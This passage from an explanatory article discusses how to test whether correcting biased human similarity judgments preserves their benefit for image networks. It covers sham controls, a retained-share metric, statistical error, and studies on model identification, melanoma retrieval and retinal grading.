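Everything else should be the same, including the images, the amount of training and the effort spent choosing settings. AligNet uses the adjusted teacher to choose triplets as well as to label them, so the museum should choose the triplets once and have each teacher label the same set.

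The sham correction shows how much damage comes from changing answers at all. The gLocal experiments also used deliberately wrong answers, in a dataset where every choice differed from the one people had made. Fitting the network to that dataset either left it unchanged or made it substantially worse. A sham correction is milder because it changes only as many answers as the real one.

The museum can then calculate the retained share of the gain:

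$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\text{corrected} - \text{unaligned}}{\text{raw} - \text{unaligned}}$$

In this invented example, accuracy is averaged over several downstream tasks. The last column covers new triplets in which body outline and ancestry favor different pairs, and gives the share in which the network picks the pair favored by outline.

| Version | Accuracy | Follows outline |
|---|---|---|
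| Unaligned | 60% | 55% |
| Raw | 68% | 62% |
| Corrected | 66% | 35% |
| Sham | 67% | 61% |

The corrected network keeps 6 of the 8 points gained, or 75%. The sham keeps 7, so the correction lost more of the gain than random editing did. If the sham had also scored 66%, the museum would have had no reason to think that the visitors' errors were useful.

Random changes are a lenient comparison, though, because they partly cancel out, while a real correction shifts many answers in the same direction. A stricter sham would shuffle the names on the evolutionary tree and "correct" the answers to fit the false tree. These changes would be just as systematic but have no basis in biology.

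The last column is essential because a correction that did nothing would retain 100% of the gain. The museum should test the network on species it did not use for training, so that the network can't do well by memorizing where whales belong.

### When the retained share is misleading

The retained share makes sense only if raw judgments clearly improved the network, and often they don't. In the gLocal experiments, one ImageNet classifier's accuracy at recognizing scenes fell from 47.2% to 44.3%. If a corrected version had scored 45.7%, the formula would give a retained share of about 50%, even though both versions were worse than the original.

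The retained share is also imprecise when gains are small. Suppose each accuracy in the example has an independent standard error of half a point. The retained share of 75% then has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If raw judgments had improved accuracy by only 2.2 points, as they did on average for the CLIP network above, that standard error would be about 29 points. The museum should therefore report the differences in accuracy alongside the retained share. Even in the invented example, the one-point gap between the corrected and sham versions would be only 1.4 standard errors, so the museum would need to repeat the training several times before relying on that gap.

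The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Testing whether the network can separate mammals from fish will favor the corrected version, while testing whether it can find sea animals may favor the raw one. Neither test shows whether the general benefit survived. To measure that, the museum needs tasks that have little to do with the correction, such as recognizing furniture or vehicles from one example. It should report results for animals separately, because an average over many unrelated tasks could hide a large loss on the few that the correction affects.

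A team that wants human-like representations because they are easier to interpret needs to measure interpretability as well as accuracy. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* compared six image models and found that none of its three interpretability measures correlated significantly with accuracy on either of two benchmarks. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a network that keeps its accuracy also stays as easy to interpret.

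### The best-fitting network may not be the right one

A flexible map can make very different networks look alike. If a new map is fitted to each network, comparing how well the networks predict the zoologists' answers may not show whether the correction worked.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 image networks. They fitted a linear map from each network to the THINGS judgments and adjusted the randomness of its answers to match the disagreement between people. They then used one fitted network to generate artificial answers, fitted all 20 networks to those answers from scratch, and checked whether the network that had generated them best predicted new ones.

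The procedure often picked the wrong network. With a few thousand triplets, it identified the right one less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With 100,000 triplets, it was right less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it stayed below 80%. The mistakes were systematic, and the procedure repeatedly chose one version of CLIP when other networks had generated the answers. Giving every map the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. Less flexible maps made the right network easier to identify, but they predicted real people's answers less accurately.

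The same thing could happen with corrections. If the museum fits a new map to the zoologists' answers before testing each network, the knowledge of ancestry that the test detects may come from the map rather than the network. The museum should measure bias on the finished representation, without further fitting. It should also concentrate on triplets where the raw and corrected networks disagree, since Avitan and Golan suggest that such items distinguish models better than random ones do.

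The museum could also try the test on artificial answers first. It would generate them from two imaginary judges, one who goes by outline and one who goes by ancestry, and check whether its procedure can identify which judge is which. If it can't, it won't be able to with real answers either.

Avitan and Golan asked which network best resembles human perception, and they accept that good predictions can be useful whatever produces them. A museum that only wants to predict its zoologists' answers about familiar animals may not need to worry about how the network makes its predictions. This matters more if the museum wants to claim that the network no longer relies on outline.

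### Similarity judgments and melanoma

*Collaborative Human-AI (CHAI)* (Codella, Lin and colleagues, 2018) came close to comparing raw and corrected judgments. The researchers wanted a system that identifies melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and supports its answer with similar images from past cases. A network trained only on diagnoses can return images that look nothing alike to the user, so they added similarity judgments from someone without medical expertise.

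Each training triplet had two similar images, $a$ and $b$, and a dissimilar one, $c$. With $D$ as the squared distance between two representations, the loss was

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + D(a,b) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D(a,c) + D(b,c)\big]\right)$$

This pulls $a$ and $b$ together until they are closer to each other than to $c$ by a set margin. The versions of the network differed in how the team chose the images:

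- The diagnosis version treated images as similar if they had the same diagnosis.
- The blind version learned from diagnoses and from 1,700 images that a non-expert had sorted into 37 groups by appearance, without knowing the diagnoses.
- The hierarchical version started from the diagnosis version and added groups that a non-expert had made within each diagnosis. Images with the same diagnosis but a different appearance never served as the dissimilar image, so the judgments could not push them apart.
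- The non-hierarchical version used the same groups within each diagnosis, but any image from another group could be the dissimilar one.

To classify a new image, the system found its nearest neighbors among the training images and counted how many were melanomas. The table shows the area under the curve, which is the probability that a random melanoma gets a higher score than a random harmless growth.

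| Neighbors used | Diagnosis | Blind | Non-hierarchical | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.734 | 0.704 | 0.713 | 0.729 |
| 5 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| 10 | 0.757 | 0.754 | 0.749 | 0.774 |
| 20 | 0.775 | 0.752 | 0.769 | 0.783 |
| 40 | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.776 | 0.786 |

The blind judgments lowered the score at every number of neighbors. The hierarchical judgments raised it at every number except three. With 20 neighbors, the score was 0.775 with diagnoses alone, 0.752 with blind judgments and 0.783 with hierarchical ones.

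The hierarchical version also returned images that looked more alike to the non-expert. Of the 20 nearest neighbors, an average of 7.0 belonged to the same visual group as the new image, compared with 4.9 for the diagnosis version and 6.1 for the blind one. This measure favors the hierarchical version because it uses the same kind of grouping the network was trained on. The non-hierarchical version scored slightly higher, at 7.3, but was worse at finding melanomas.

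These results suggest that ordinary judgments can help once they no longer conflict with the facts. A non-expert may notice useful differences among melanomas but wrongly group a melanoma with a harmless mole. Codella and colleagues used the judgments only to compare lesions with the same diagnosis, which kept the useful distinctions and excluded the mistaken groupings.

However, the experiment is weak evidence that this was the cause. The team used AlexNet, an old and fairly simple network, and appears to have relied on one annotator for each set of groups. The hierarchical version used 1,000 images and 47 groups, and had an extra stage of training after learning the diagnoses. The blind version used different images and learned everything at once. Any of these differences could have affected the scores.

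The paper also gives no error bars. If a fifth of the 600 test images were melanomas, each score would have a standard error of about 0.027. The error in the difference between two versions would be smaller, since all versions were tested on the same images, but a difference of 0.008 could still easily be due to chance.

The study would have benefited from a sham control, in which the team divided each diagnosis into random groups and trained on those in the same way. If the score had still risen to 0.783, the improvement would have come from the extra training rather than the non-expert's judgments.

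The retained share is meaningless here. With 20 neighbors it is

$$\frac{0.783 - 0.775}{0.752 - 0.775} \approx -35\%$$

because the raw judgments made the network worse and left no gain to retain. The experiment is therefore evidence that a correction can make harmful judgments useful, which is encouraging, but it can't show whether a correction preserves a benefit.

### Better labels for eye disease

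Krause and colleagues worked with grades rather than similarity judgments, but their results show why a team needs corrected answers for testing. Three retina specialists graded photographs independently, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Individually, the specialists had found only 74% to 82% of the cases that the panel later agreed were moderate or worse. A majority vote of the three found 88%, so about one case in eight was identified only through discussion.

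These missed cases affected which improvements the team could see. When the network had to detect even mild disease, sharper images raised its score by less than one point out of 100 measured against the majority vote, but from 95.2 to 98.4 measured against the consensus. The sharper images probably helped the network find tiny lesions that the majority had missed, and those detections counted as errors against the majority vote. A museum that tests its corrected network against raw answers could likewise mistake an improvement for a loss.

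Krause and colleagues report that a small set of consensus grades substantially improved their network. For moderate or worse disease, the new system scored 98.6, up from 94.2 for an earlier one. But they used the 3,737 consensus grades, equal to about 0.2% of the training images, to choose settings such as image sharpness, not to train the network. The new system also had more training images and a newer design. No version used ordinary grades to choose the settings, so the contribution of the consensus grades is unknown. The team leaves training on consensus grades for future work, and the 2026 studies of wounds and chest X-rays did not train on experts' own similarity judgments either.

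### Can the bias be separated from the benefit?

The gains may survive correction because they may come largely from coarse structure, while many errors are more specific. The gLocal map gives some support for this, since it mostly changed the ten directions in which images vary most and left finer differences close to the original. If the useful part of human judgment is in those ten directions, the museum could correct many details without changing it.

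Coarse structure may not require human judgments. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes networks trained from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into only 2 to 64 classes, which came from another network's representations or from raw pixels. These networks matched the THINGS judgments better than every other network in the comparison. A team might get the broad groups from this kind of training and use human judgments only for distinctions that people make reliably.

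But this result can also support the opposite view, because a network that resembles people without ever having seen their answers may also share their mistakes. It could group whales with sharks, for example, because they look alike in photographs. The bias and the coarse structure would then have the same source. Matching THINGS also doesn't show that these networks learn new tasks better.

The pessimistic view is that correcting a bias can remove a shortcut that makes human judgments useful. Someone who sees one example of an unfamiliar animal has to guess what else belongs with it, and body outline is usually a good guide. Suppose outline gives the right answer for 90 animals out of 100, with whales and bats among the exceptions. A network trained on corrected judgments to ignore outline might get the exceptions right but only 70 animals right overall, because it would rely on features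 that are hard to see in a photograph.

Which view is right may depend on the network. A linear map makes the same change to every item, so it can't move the whale alone. It can reduce the influence of outline for all animals, which would also weaken many good guesses. Or it can increase the influence of a feature that whales share with cows but not with sharks, which would do less harm but is possible only if the network already represents that feature. CLIP learned from captions, so it may represent whales and cows as mammals. A network that learned only from unlabelled pictures may not, so the same correction could do more harm there.

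The museum could test this by applying the correction at several strengths, such as a quarter, half and all of the change. If the bias is separable, the network should rely less on outline as the strength increases, while its accuracy on other tasks stays level. If accuracy falls steadily along with the bias, and falls further than it does with a sham correction of the same strength, the visitors' error was probably helping the network with those tasks.

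Varying the number of labelled examples can also help explain why a corrected network does worse than the raw one. A helpful assumption matters most when examples are scarce. If the corrected network does worse with one example per category but catches up with 100, it has probably lost such an assumption. If the gap remains, the correction or the fitting has more likely destroyed information about the images. Correcting a bias unrelated to the items, such as a preference for the picture on the left, should produce no gap.
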